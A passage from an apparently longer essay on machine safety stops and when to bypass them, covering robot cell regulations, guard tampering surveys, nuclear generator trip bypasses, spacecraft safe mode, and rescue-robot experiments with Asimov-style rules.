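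Lockout is meant to protect employees, so it doesn't apply to a robot that replaces its own gripper in an empty cell. But the robot can't repair itself while people are working on it, because it needs the power on and the gate closed, and they need the power locked off.

### Most of the danger is inside the fence

Robots seldom kill people at work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths over those 26 years. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, a robot struck the worker in 78% of these cases, often during maintenance. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths.

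Severe injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

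OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan which indicate that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, maintenance, repair, testing, setup or adjustment. Patrick Davison, then director of standards development at a US robot trade association, goes further in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*: "It's very unlikely for serious injuries to happen during production." These accounts are consistent, but the exact share of injuries that happen during maintenance, setup and programming remains uncertain.

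During production, the fence keeps people away from the robot, so most of the remaining injuries will happen to those whose work takes them inside. A large share of injuries during maintenance would therefore not prove that maintenance procedures are poor. A complete ban on self-repair could make factories more dangerous, because technicians would have to go in to replace grippers that a robot could have replaced by itself in a closed cell.

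### European limits on machines that change themselves

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. It includes rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Its definitions don't include "self-evolving", but its rules on safety components link the term to machine learning.

The control system of such a machine must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be able to record data about its software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it remains safe.

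Under another rule, which applies whether or not a machine learns, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" by the machine or its operators if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. This includes changes made during a learning phase.

The robot in the previous section that fitted itself with a longer arm would probably break the rule on movement space as soon as it reached past its old limit, even if it had not changed any safety settings. The rule on settings does not forbid every change. Its wording might allow the robot to move the scanner boundary further out, since that would make the long arm safer, but the robot would need a reliable way to tell a safer setting from a more dangerous one.

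The regulation accommodates planned repairs more easily. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain further protective measures. Fitting an identical arm under the manufacturer's repair plan would not count. A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, but this rule is awkward to apply when a robot makes one without being told to. The regulation exempts research machines built for temporary use in laboratories, and this exemption would cover most experiments with self-repairing robots.

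Some of these duties may still change. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), issued in January with the backing of machine builders, asked to delay the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives also wanted to postpone the rules for self-evolving control systems. The starting date has not moved. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, still gives the date as 20 January 2027.

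The European Union amended its Machinery Regulation in July 2026 to prevent machines that contain AI from falling under two overlapping sets of rules. Most of the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the AI Act. The European Commission has to add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no change to the limits on self-evolving machines. Manufacturers may therefore have to work with those limits for up to a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

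### Lost production and bypassed guards

Stopping and restarting a cell takes time. According to Sorin's *Easy and Unobtrusive Failure Recovery* (2021), after a robot fails, the operator returns every robot to its home position by hand, removes half-finished work, makes the repair, leaves the cell and restarts the software. Sorin, writing for a company that sells a faster recovery method, says that failures cause a disproportionate amount of downtime but gives no figures.

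Suppose the carton conveyor jams ten times in an eight-hour shift. The full procedure takes three minutes each time, but an operator who has bypassed the gate switch can reach in and clear the jam in one minute. Bypassing the switch saves 20 minutes a shift, or about 4% of working time, but the robot may keep moving while the operator's arm is inside.

Workers often bypass guards. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on two surveys for Germany's accident insurers. In the larger one, 940 safety specialists, mainly concerned with metalworking firms, estimated on average that workers had permanently tampered with 14% of protective devices and temporarily tampered with another 23%. The tasks they mentioned most often were troubleshooting and setting up.

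For the smaller survey, inspectors examined 202 cases of tampering and interviewed operators. Some machines could not perform certain operations unless someone bypassed a guard. Others gave a poor view of the work. Operators rated the danger lower than inspectors did, and many faced no consequences for tampering. The inspectors chose these cases because they had found tampering, so the cases help to explain why people do it but can't show how common it is. The study relied on the specialists' estimates for that.

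DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their estimate that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 10% with a permanent bypass. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because people unaware of it may trust the guard. Troubleshooting was again the task respondents named most often (63.3%), followed by setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%).

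The 37% and 27.2% figures measure different things, so the fall between them does not show that bypassing became less common. The earlier figure is a share of protective devices, mostly in metalworking, while the later one is a share of machines in many industries. In wood and metal processing, the later estimate was 39.6%. More than half of the respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade, but the insurers recruited them partly through trade fairs and social media, so they may not be typical of German industry.

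Just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard in a company they worked for or supervised. Where managers tolerated bypassing at least sometimes, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines are hard to run otherwise. About one respondent in five had seen the manufacturer's staff bypass a safeguard, and some machines arrived with a spare part for defeating the safety switch.

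EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, to bypassed safeguards. Failures of the switches themselves are a minor problem by comparison. Designers often build robot-cell interlocks to performance level d in ISO 13849-1, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A cell that runs 6,000 hours a year would average fewer than one such failure in about 170 years, but a worker can defeat its interlock in a few seconds with a strip of tape. Making the switch more reliable would not remove the incentive to do this, because the tape would still save 20 minutes a shift.

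### Ways to shorten a stop

*Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, argues for removing the incentive to bypass guards. Often the simplest way is to move the work outside the fence. If a carton usually jams at the same place, the designer can put a small hatch there, or a lever that frees the carton from outside. The Machinery Regulation requires adjustment and maintenance points to be outside danger zones unless this is technically impossible, in which case the manufacturer must make the work safe in another way.

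Some tasks need a person near a moving robot, for example to see why a gripper keeps missing. For these, ISO 10218 provides a manual mode in which the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The operator holds a three-position enabling switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard in a panic stops the robot. If the operator takes half a second to react, the tool travels 12.5 centimetres at 250 millimetres per second, compared with a metre at a working speed of two metres per second.

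Under the Machinery Regulation, a mode that allows hazardous movement with a guard open must disable all other modes, require continuous pressure on a control, reduce the risk and prevent anyone from triggering movement through the machine's sensors. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, it needs other measures that make the work area safe. The emergency stop must work throughout. To return to full speed, the operator leaves the cell, closes the gate and performs the normal reset.

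Automatic restart is also legal in some cells. For a machine in automatic mode, the regulation allows a restart without human intervention "provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation". In practice, this means that either nobody can get completely past the safeguard or sensors can detect a person anywhere in the danger zone. For example, a worker might load parts through an opening that is too small to climb through and has a light curtain across it. Any arm inside the opening interrupts the beams, so the robot can safely resume when the beams are clear and the control system has checked the curtain. A walk-in gate doesn't qualify if the only scanner covers just the floor beside it, because someone could be standing undetected behind a pallet. A robot may not restart by itself after an emergency stop, however good its sensors are.

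Robots that share a workspace with people can use a similar method, slowing down and stopping as someone approaches and continuing once the person has moved away. Sensors replace the person at the reset button in checking that the area is clear, so a blind spot in their coverage matters as much as one in that person's view would. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition of the standard incorporated the separate specification for these collaborative applications.

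In the later German survey, 72.4% of respondents favoured intelligent safeguards, including cameras that can distinguish people from machinery. Such a camera could allow more automatic restarts, but if it mistook a kneeling operator for a stack of cartons, the robot would restart with the operator still inside. According to the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, so a manufacturer couldn't certify a camera of that kind itself.

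A large cell does not always have to stop completely. Sorin describes a system in which the other robots keep working while an operator repairs one of them. This is acceptable only if the robots still running can't reach the operator and can't push a part or a conveyor into the area. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 introduces a "normal stop", which halts the robot safely without, for example, dropping its load. IBF Solutions says the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which some operators press whenever they want a pause.

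Ideally, nobody would have to enter the cell to clear a jam. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene, and a robot that shakes a carton loose or replaces its own worn suction cup would help to meet that requirement. It would not need a reset as long as the gate stayed closed and the manufacturer had planned and tested the repair. Emergency generators are designed to bypass some of their own automatic shutdowns, but factory robots have no equivalent. If the repair failed and someone had to open the gate, the robot could not restart until someone pressed the reset button.

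## Emergency generators and spacecraft that switch off their own protection

The emergency generators at a nuclear power plant keep running through many faults that would normally shut them down. After a reactor stops, its fuel continues to give off heat, and most plants need electric pumps to carry that heat away. If the grid that normally powers the pumps fails, diesel generators start automatically. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees these generators in the United States, and its *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021) states that they may have to run for up to 30 days. Shutting down a generator to protect its engine could leave the reactor without cooling.

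### Protection in a test and in an emergency

Plant staff test each generator regularly. The plant doesn't need the generator's electricity during a test, so an unnecessary stop does little harm, while a ruined engine might be unavailable when the grid fails. The control system therefore stops the engine at almost any sign of trouble. The NRC's *Emergency Diesel Generator Control and Monitoring* (2011), a chapter from a training course, lists typical conditions that trigger a stop during a test: hot cooling water, a low water level, hot lubricating oil, high pressure in the crankcase and a fire alarm in the generator room.

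In an accident, the control system bypasses all of these, and "the engine becomes sacrificial", in the NRC's words. The emergency start signal energises a relay, which opens a contact in the line between the sensors and the shutdown circuit. The sensors still work but can no longer stop the engine. The same signal disables the normal stop button. Operators can still use the emergency stop, but they must press both of its buttons, so that knocking against one does not cut the power.

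Four trips stay active at all times in the chapter's generic plant. The overspeed trip acts if the engine runs too fast, which can happen when the generator suddenly loses its load or the governor that controls the fuel fails. It usually acts at 115% of nominal speed, or 1,035 revolutions per minute for an engine rated at 900. The differential trip compares the current at the two ends of each generator winding and acts if they differ, because a difference means that current is escaping through a fault inside the machine. According to the NRC's 2021 guide, both trips must act immediately.

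The other two trips respond to low oil pressure and to excessive current. Running without oil pressure soon destroys an engine. A short circuit in the plant's switchgear would quickly destroy the generator, which could not hold its voltage in the meantime. The NRC argues that keeping a generator running in these conditions is not justified because a second one is available. The argument is weaker if the second generator has already failed, but even then the plant would gain only a little more power before losing the first.

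A false alarm from one of these four trips would still stop a healthy engine in an emergency. Designers reduce this risk with the voting described earlier for robot sensors. In a typical circuit, at least two of three oil-pressure switches must agree before the engine stops. The circuit also ignores the switches for the first seven seconds after the engine reaches 800 revolutions per minute, because pressure needs time to build up. Once triggered, the shutdown relay stays latched until someone resets it manually.

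A bypassed trip still sounds an alarm in the control room because the fault may be real and operators may have time to respond. If the cooling water is too hot, they can reduce the load on the engine. If the other generator is supplying the plant, they can shut down the hot one and save it for later use. NRC guidance allows a bypass only where operators have enough time to react to the alarm. This excludes overspeed, which could destroy an engine before they could act.

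Plants differ in which trips they keep active in an emergency. The NRC's *List of NPPs*, a staff table of bypass arrangements at US nuclear power plants, shows that Comanche Peak in Texas keeps only the overspeed and differential trips and bypasses 18 others, including low oil pressure. Callaway in Missouri keeps six active, including the one for hot cooling water. Surry in Virginia and a few other plants bypass none. At Braidwood in Illinois, the electrical trips stay active if only the grid has failed, but the control system bypasses them if the reactor also needs emergency cooling water. The staff compiled the table from licensing documents and advise checking it against each plant's drawings.

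That advice is sensible, because a bypass included in the design may not work as wired. The NRC's *IE Circular 77-16, Emergency Diesel Generator Electrical Trip Lock-out Features* (1977) describes a case at Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania. In June 1977 the plant's owner reported that staff had been testing the bypass when the circuit breaker between the generator and the plant opened, although it should have stayed closed. The generator had two relays that monitored the voltage of its field winding, the coil that makes its magnetic field. The control system correctly bypassed the relay supplied by the owner. It did not bypass the other, which the manufacturer had supplied and nobody had disconnected during acceptance testing.

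The forgotten relay opened the breaker when the relay lost power. This wiring is safe for equipment that can stop without causing harm, but here a broken wire could have cut off the plant's emergency power. The owner disconnected the relay's contacts and repeated the test successfully. Earlier tests had missed the fault because staff had not carried out the procedures properly. The NRC told all other licence holders to check their circuits.

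The bypass also depends on how the generator is running. Operators who expect trouble on the grid may be tempted to start a generator early and connect it to the grid. The NRC warned in 1984 that this is likely to do more harm than good, because the generator's normal protective trips, such as the one for overload, are active while it is connected, so a grid disturbance could shut down the backup generator.

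### Issue 110

In December 1984, NRC staff questioned the practice of bypassing trips in an emergency. If a fault was real, a bypassed trip might let a generator, pump or valve motor destroy itself when operators could have stopped it, corrected the fault and restarted it in time. The NRC's *Issue 110* discusses whether plants would be safer with every trip active in an emergency, leaving operators to restore any equipment that stopped. This would protect the equipment better, but it would also cause more stops for conditions that did not threaten the equipment, and more spurious trips to distract operators during an accident.

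The staff examined this with event trees. An event tree begins with one event, here a signal that starts the plant's emergency equipment, and branches wherever a system could work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the chances of all the sequences that end in a damaged reactor core gives the total risk. The staff modelled a simplified plant with two sets of safety injection pumps, two diesel generators, and three emergency feedwater pumps, two driven by electricity and one by steam.

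The staff compared the existing arrangement with two cases in which all trips were active. In Case 1, they doubled the rate at which equipment failed after starting, and in Case 2 they multiplied it by five. They chose these multipliers to illustrate a trend, without measuring them, and believed the real increase would be much smaller.

| | Existing bypass | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate of failures to keep running | 1 | 2 | 5 |
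| Trips that operators can recover from in a few minutes | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Trips with a moderate recovery time | 15% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Trips with a long recovery time | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Chance of core damage, per 10,000 emergency starts | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The percentages follow from another assumption, that all the additional trips would be minor. If the existing arrangement produces 100 trips, 80 are quick to recover from. Doubling the total adds 100 quick ones, which makes 180 out of 200, or 90%. The staff also assumed that more trips would not make operators more likely to fail at restoring equipment, although they expected the extra stress to have some effect. Both assumptions could make active trips look safer than they are.

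The document's table gives the results per reactor-year, but its text gives them per emergency start. The text must be right if the model worked as described, because the event trees begin with an emergency start. If a plant had one such start every ten years, a risk of 1.4 in 10,000 per start would be only 1.4 in 100,000 per year.

The three results lie on a straight line, and doubling the present failure rate adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk. If active trips did increase failures by 10%, the risk would rise from 1.4 to about 1.45 in 10,000. An increase that small would be a weak reason to prefer either arrangement.

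However, the model could only show active trips raising the risk, because it included the additional interruptions as a higher failure rate but left out the engines that an early stop would have saved. The staff acknowledged this omission and discussed the benefit separately. Plant statistics showed that spurious trips were more frequent than valid ones. The staff argued that the harm would therefore exceed the benefit even if every valid trip helped, as long as both kinds were equally important. They also thought that a short interruption early in an accident, while core conditions are changing fast, is probably worse than a longer one later, when more staff and equipment are available.

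The NRC dropped the issue on these grounds. The argument about timing is persuasive, but the one about numbers holds only if the two kinds of trip are equally important. A spurious trip interrupts the power for a while, whereas a real fault that nobody stops may destroy the generator.

Issue 110 included a second concern, which also applies to the tracked robot in the collapsed building. After a trip, some equipment cannot run again until someone resets it, and plants had designed most of their reset controls for normal operation and maintenance. In an accident, radiation or steam might make the area around a control too dangerous to enter. A trip would then put the equipment out of action even if nothing was wrong with it. One proposed solution was to make plants survey their reset controls and move any that people could not reach.

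The NRC decided that this was unnecessary. Its licensing guidance already required resets to be readily achievable, and the controls for emergency systems were typically in the control room. Some equipment also resets itself while an emergency signal is present. If a high-pressure injection pump trips because its supply voltage is too low, it restarts automatically once the diesel generator is supplying power. A factory robot is not allowed to restart automatically after someone has opened its gate because a person could still be inside the enclosure, a risk that does not apply to an injection pump.

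### The question returns in 2022

In February 2022 an NRC engineer, Vijay Goel, proposed a generic issue about bypassing generator trips when a plant loses power from the grid. That July, *Review of Pre GI 021, Proposed Generic Issue on Bypassing Protective Trips* (Rahimi, 2022) reported that the staff would not take it further because the added risk fell below the threshold for continuing.

*Summary of EDG protection trips bypass risk significance assessment*, an undated staff calculation by Wood, estimates the risk using existing models of four reactors. Wood first assumed that a bypass would let faults damage generators so badly that failed ones could not be restored. He then added a 30% increase in the chances of generators failing while running and of several failing from a shared cause. He called the increase "highly speculative" because nothing clearly linked the bypass to more failures.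 The figures below are cases of core damage per million years of reactor operation.

| Reactor | Existing estimate | Added if no failed generator can be restored | Added if failures also rise by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catawba 1 | 39 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Sequoyah 1 | 69 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| Braidwood 1 | 18 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Brunswick 1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0.089 |

NRC guidelines treat an increase in risk of less than 1 in a million per year as very small, and one between 1 and 10 in a million as small and usually acceptable at plants like these. Catawba's increase exceeded 1 in a million under the first assumption because a complete loss of electricity accounts for a large part of its risk. Including earthquakes, hurricanes and high winds raised the plant's increase from 1.9 to 3 in a million. Brunswick's risk did not change under the first assumption because its model had never included anyone restoring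 a generator.

The second assumption addresses a gap in the evidence. Engineers estimate failure rates mainly from tests, but engines run under different conditions in tests than in emergencies. For gas-turbine generators, the NRC's 2021 guide does not count a test as a failure if the machine stopped because of a trip that would be bypassed in an emergency. This is reasonable if the trip was spurious, but if the fault was real, nobody knows how much longer the machine would have run.

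Wood estimated only the possible harm from bypassing trips, while Issue 110 estimated only the benefit of fewer spurious stops. A designer deciding whether to bypass a particular trip has to weigh both together.

### A rule for deciding

A simple version needs only four probabilities. Let q be the chance that a real fault occurs during the job, and d the chance that such a fault destroys the machine before the job is done. Let s be the chance of a spurious trip, and r the chance that nobody restores a tripped machine in time.

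With the trip active, the machine stops for a real fault or a spurious one, and the job fails if nobody restores it in time. The probability of failure is (q + s) × r. With the trip bypassed, the job fails only if a real fault destroys the machine, which has probability q × d. Bypassing is better when q × d is smaller than (q + s) × r.

Suppose that a real fault occurs in one job in a hundred (q = 0.01), half of these faults would destroy the machine too soon (d = 0.5), and one in five tripped machines stays off too long (r = 0.2).

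| Chance of a spurious trip (s) | Job fails with trip active | Job fails with trip bypassed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.005 | Keep the trip |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Either |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.005 | Bypass it |

The break-even point is s = q × (d / r − 1), which is 0.015 here. If operators are at least as likely to lose a stopped machine as the fault is to destroy a running one (r ≥ d), the break-even point is zero or below, so any spurious trips make bypassing the better choice.

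The rule explains most of what plants do with their generators. An engine that overspeeds will almost certainly destroy itself, so d is close to 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even point rises to 0.04, and the trip is worth keeping unless spurious trips are more than four times as common as real faults. Voting between sensors makes spurious trips rarer, which strengthens the case for keeping the trips that remain. When a fault develops slowly, as overheating does, the alarm gives operators time to reduce the load. If that lowers d from 0.5 to 0.2, bypassing the trip is at least as good as keeping it, however rare spurious trips are.

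It also explains why a factory robot and the tracked robot need different designs. In a factory, where help is close by, r might be 0.01. The break-even point is 0.49, so the trip should stay active unless almost half of all jobs have a spurious trip. In the collapsed building, r is close to 1, so a stop for a loose plug almost always ends the rescue, even if the motor would have lasted long enough for the robot to reach the trapped person.

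The calculation assumes that the trip detects every real fault early enough to prevent damage. It also assumes that a real fault and a spurious trip do not occur in the same job, and that a restored machine then runs until the job is finished. It assumes that a short enough interruption does no harm, although the NRC staff thought that even a brief loss of power early in an accident could be serious. The last assumption is that the job depends on one machine. If a second generator can take over, losing the first matters less, unless the same cause disables both.

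Using the same r for both kinds of trip is also a simplification, because a healthy machine is usually easier to restart than a faulty one. Suppose operators fail to restore 40% of machines with a real fault but only 10% of healthy ones. The probability of failure with the trip active becomes 0.01 × 0.4 + s × 0.1, and the break-even point falls from 0.015 to 0.01. The numbers are also hard to obtain. Staff can count spurious trips during tests, but to measure d they would have to let faulty machines run until they broke.

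The most important omission is the harm that a faulty machine can do to its surroundings while it keeps running. Let h be the average harm from a real fault with the trip bypassed, on a scale where failing the job counts as 1. The bypassed side of the comparison becomes q × (d + h). In the last row of the table, bypassing remains better only while h is below 0.3. If running with a fault would typically injure someone, and the designer considers that as bad as failing the job, h is 1. The bypassed side then rises to 0.015, compared with 0.008 for the active trip, so the trip should stay active.

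For a diesel engine in a locked room, h is usually small, which is a large part of why plants can sacrifice one. It is not zero, because the trips that plants typically bypass include the room's fire alarm, and a fire could spread. A gas turbine can throw out pieces of its rotor when it breaks, so the NRC wants nearby safety equipment, including other generators, to be protected from them. A robot working beside people, like the tracked robot among its rescuers, has no walls separating it from them.

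### Battleshort switches

Some military equipment has a switch for the same purpose, called a battleshort. It bypasses protective shutdowns so that the equipment keeps working in combat, even at the risk of damage or injury. The name comes from bridging, or shorting, fuses before a battle so that a blown fuse could not disable a system. Shutting down a warship's overheating radar in peacetime saves an expensive transmitter, but if a missile is approaching, the crew could lose the ship while the transmitter cools.

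The emergency start signal bypasses a generator's protection automatically, whereas a person decides when to use a battleshort and can consider things that no sensor measures, such as whether an attack is likely. But that person may also forget to switch it on, or leave it on afterwards, like the factory workers who leave tape on a gate switch. A designer can limit the damage from such mistakes by making the switch visible, sounding an alarm while it is on and restricting what it bypasses. Bypassing a thermal cut-out mainly puts the transmitter at risk, but bypassing an interlock on the door of a high-voltage cabinet endangers whoever opens it, so h is much larger and the case for the bypass is much weaker.

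### New Horizons

Spacecraft have a protective stop called safe mode. When the onboard software detects a serious fault, it abandons the planned observations, keeps essential systems running, points the antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. On a long cruise this does little harm, because the spacecraft has nothing to run into and the controllers have plenty of time.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Controllers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory lost contact with it at 1:54 p.m. US Eastern time. The probe's software had detected a problem, switched from the main computer to the backup and commanded the backup to contact Earth. The signal returned at 3:15 p.m.

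NASA announced the next day that the cause was a timing flaw in the commands controllers had sent, and that no hardware or software had failed. Compressing stored data while writing the flyby commands to memory had overloaded the main computer. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach the probe, so controllers waited nine hours for each reply. They resumed normal observations on 7 July. NASA said the lost observations did not affect any of the mission's primary objectives.

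The same stop on 14 July could have ruined the mission. New Horizons passed Pluto at about 14 kilometres per second and could not turn back. One exchange with Earth took nine hours, in which the spacecraft travelled about 450,000 kilometres. If it had entered safe mode just before its closest approach, about 12,500 kilometres from the surface, it would have been far beyond Pluto by the time the first instructions arrived. In the rule, r was small on 4 July and close to 1 during the flyby.

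The mission team had planned for this and ran the probe in what it called encounter mode for the nine days around the flyby, starting on 7 July. If a serious fault occurred, the software would try to restore the affected system itself, for instance by restarting a computer or switching to its backup. It would then rejoin the observation schedule at the current point instead of turning to Earth and waiting. Deep Space One had tested a more elaborate form of self-recovery 16 years earlier.

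The bypass on a diesel generator keeps the machine running with its fault, whereas in encounter mode the software would still have interrupted the work to deal with the fault. Encounter mode removed only the wait for human permission. This lowers r without raising the chance that a fault destroys the machine, so it is the better choice for any machine that can recover by itself. The injection pumps that restart automatically when power returns use the same approach.

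An automatic restart is risky because the same problem may occur again. If the flyby commands had contained the same timing flaw, the probe could have overloaded its computer again after each recovery, with nobody able to intervene in time. NASA had checked that the remaining schedule included no similar operation. When the probe's signal arrived on the evening of 14 July, controllers found that nothing had triggered its fault-protection rules, so the flyby did not test the new response.

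## Robots that must risk themselves to save someone

Engineers who bypass an emergency generator's trips have decided in advance that the engine matters less than the reactor. A mobile robot may have to weigh its own safety against a person's during an emergency, when it detects someone in danger and can help only by risking itself. *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), a short story, introduced the best-known rules for such a robot.

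Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes these laws among its hand-written rules for robots. It notes that Asimov added another law in 1985, which places humanity as a whole above any individual.

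### Why Speedy runs in circles

In "Runaround", the engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the Sun's heat. Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but there is something dangerous nearby. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. The robot approaches, retreats and ends up circling the pool while the men run out of time.

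If the laws were strictly ranked, as their wording suggests, the order would take priority and Speedy would walk into the danger. The plot works only because the laws behave like weights. Suppose the casual order has a constant weight of 12, and the danger to an ordinary robot falls steadily from 10 at the pool to zero 200 metres away. An ordinary robot would fetch the selenium, because the danger never outweighs the order. If Speedy's makers tripled the weight of self-protection, the danger would count as 30 at the pool and would equal the order at the distance r where 30 × (1 − r/200) = 12, which is 120 metres.

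Inside that distance the danger outweighs the order and the robot moves away, and beyond it the order brings the robot back. The balance is the same all the way round the pool, so the robot has no reason to stop at any particular point. An order with a weight above 30 would have sent Speedy all the way in, but by the time the men find him he no longer responds to new orders. They also try changing the danger, but this only moves him to a different path. In the example, making the danger 50% stronger would widen the circle to 147 metres.

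Powell finally walks out into the heat, where Speedy can see that he will die without help. This triggers the First Law, which outweighs the other two at any distance from the pool, and Speedy rescues him. Both men had been in danger all along, since they could not survive without the selenium, but Speedy could not have known that from a casual order to fetch some.

### A robot that blocks the way to a hole

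Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested a rule much like the First Law on real robots. They used e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of an ice-hockey puck, with one as the rescuer and another as a proxy for a human. The danger was a virtual hole, a square marked on a robot-football pitch, as Winfield (2014) explains in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the experiment. The researchers gave the rescuer the hole's position, but the proxy had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it. The rescuer also had its own destination, so saving the proxy meant leaving its route.

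The rescuer chose its movements using what the team called a consequence engine, a program that simulates each possible action before the robot acts. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the program tested about 30 actions every half second, simulating each up to about 70 centimetres ahead. It ran on a laptop connected to the robot over Wi-Fi, while a camera system tracked everything in the arena.

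The program scored each predicted outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), separately for the robot and the person. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) illustrates this with four actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
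| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

Under this rule, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself if the person would be equally safe whatever it did. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest danger score for the person, even if that action endangers the robot. Here it goes ahead right and accepts a collision, because that gives the person a danger score of 4 instead of 10.

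In trials without a proxy, the rescuer drove round the hole to its destination. With one proxy present, it left its route, headed the proxy off and then carried on, and this worked in every run. The robots did not have to collide, because the proxy's own obstacle-avoidance program turned it away when the rescuer got close. The result therefore depended partly on how the proxy behaved, since a distracted pedestrian might step round the robot and still fall in.

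### Two people at risk

The researchers then added a second proxy and arranged the start so that the rescuer would detect both at about the same time. In 33 runs, it saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in about 58% of runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 73%.

Winfield says the rescuer clearly had time to reach one of the two proxies, but it sometimes set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield and colleagues describe the robot as, in effect, "memoryless", because its consequence engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of the previous choice.

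Changing direction even once can prevent the rescuer from saving either proxy. Suppose the rescuer is midway between two interception points, each 30 centimetres away, and moves at 10 centimetres per second. It can reach either point in 3 seconds. If it heads for one for half a second and then turns back, it needs another 3.5 seconds to reach the other, for a total of 4 seconds. If both proxies reach the hole after 3.8 seconds, both fall in.

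The robot can dither because each rescue saves one proxy and loses one, so both score the same on the published scale. They would always tie in a perfectly symmetrical experiment, but real robots never repeat a run exactly. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) attributes the differences in outcome to noise and starting conditions. If one proxy sets off slightly early, for example, the same rescue may remain the better choice at every check. In the three runs in which the robot saved both proxies, it happened to divert the first quickly, and small differences in the proxies' paths left just enough time to reach the second.

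Some noise has the opposite effect, since a measurement error that changes every half second could favour a different proxy each time and cause the dithering. The totals for the 33 runs do not show how often each kind of noise mattered.

The team could have given the robot a rule for choosing. In a passage of their paper quoted by the electronics magazine Elektor, they say they decided against it because they thought such a rule needed ethical grounds, not engineering ones. They also wanted to see how the robot handled a balanced dilemma. This was reasonable in an experiment, but if the robot had tossed a coin and kept to the result, it could have saved one proxy every time without favouring either.

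### Committing to one person

Across the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of the 66 proxies. If it had picked one at the start of each run and kept going toward it, it should have saved at least 33. Yet Winfield and colleagues call remembering the first decision and sticking to it "just as bad".

That criticism seems too harsh for this experiment, in which both proxies were in equal danger throughout. It is fairer outside the laboratory, where the first person might stop at the edge of the hole without help, or the camera might have mistaken a coat for a person. A robot that could not change its target would then keep guarding a coat or someone who was already safe while somebody else fell in.

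A designer could instead let the robot switch only when another action is clearly better. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built such a margin into a later robot, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, to stop it from changing course over tiny differences. Its software scored each action and imposed the best one only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2.

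Taken literally, this margin would not solve the problem of two people at risk. If both rescues scored 0.9, neither would win by 0.2, so the robot would carry on with what it was doing. A robot already on its way to one of them would keep going, but one still on its original errand would drive past both. It would be better for the software to pick one of the tied rescues at random, then switch only if an alternative beat the current target by the margin. The software could also count the time lost in turning round against switching.

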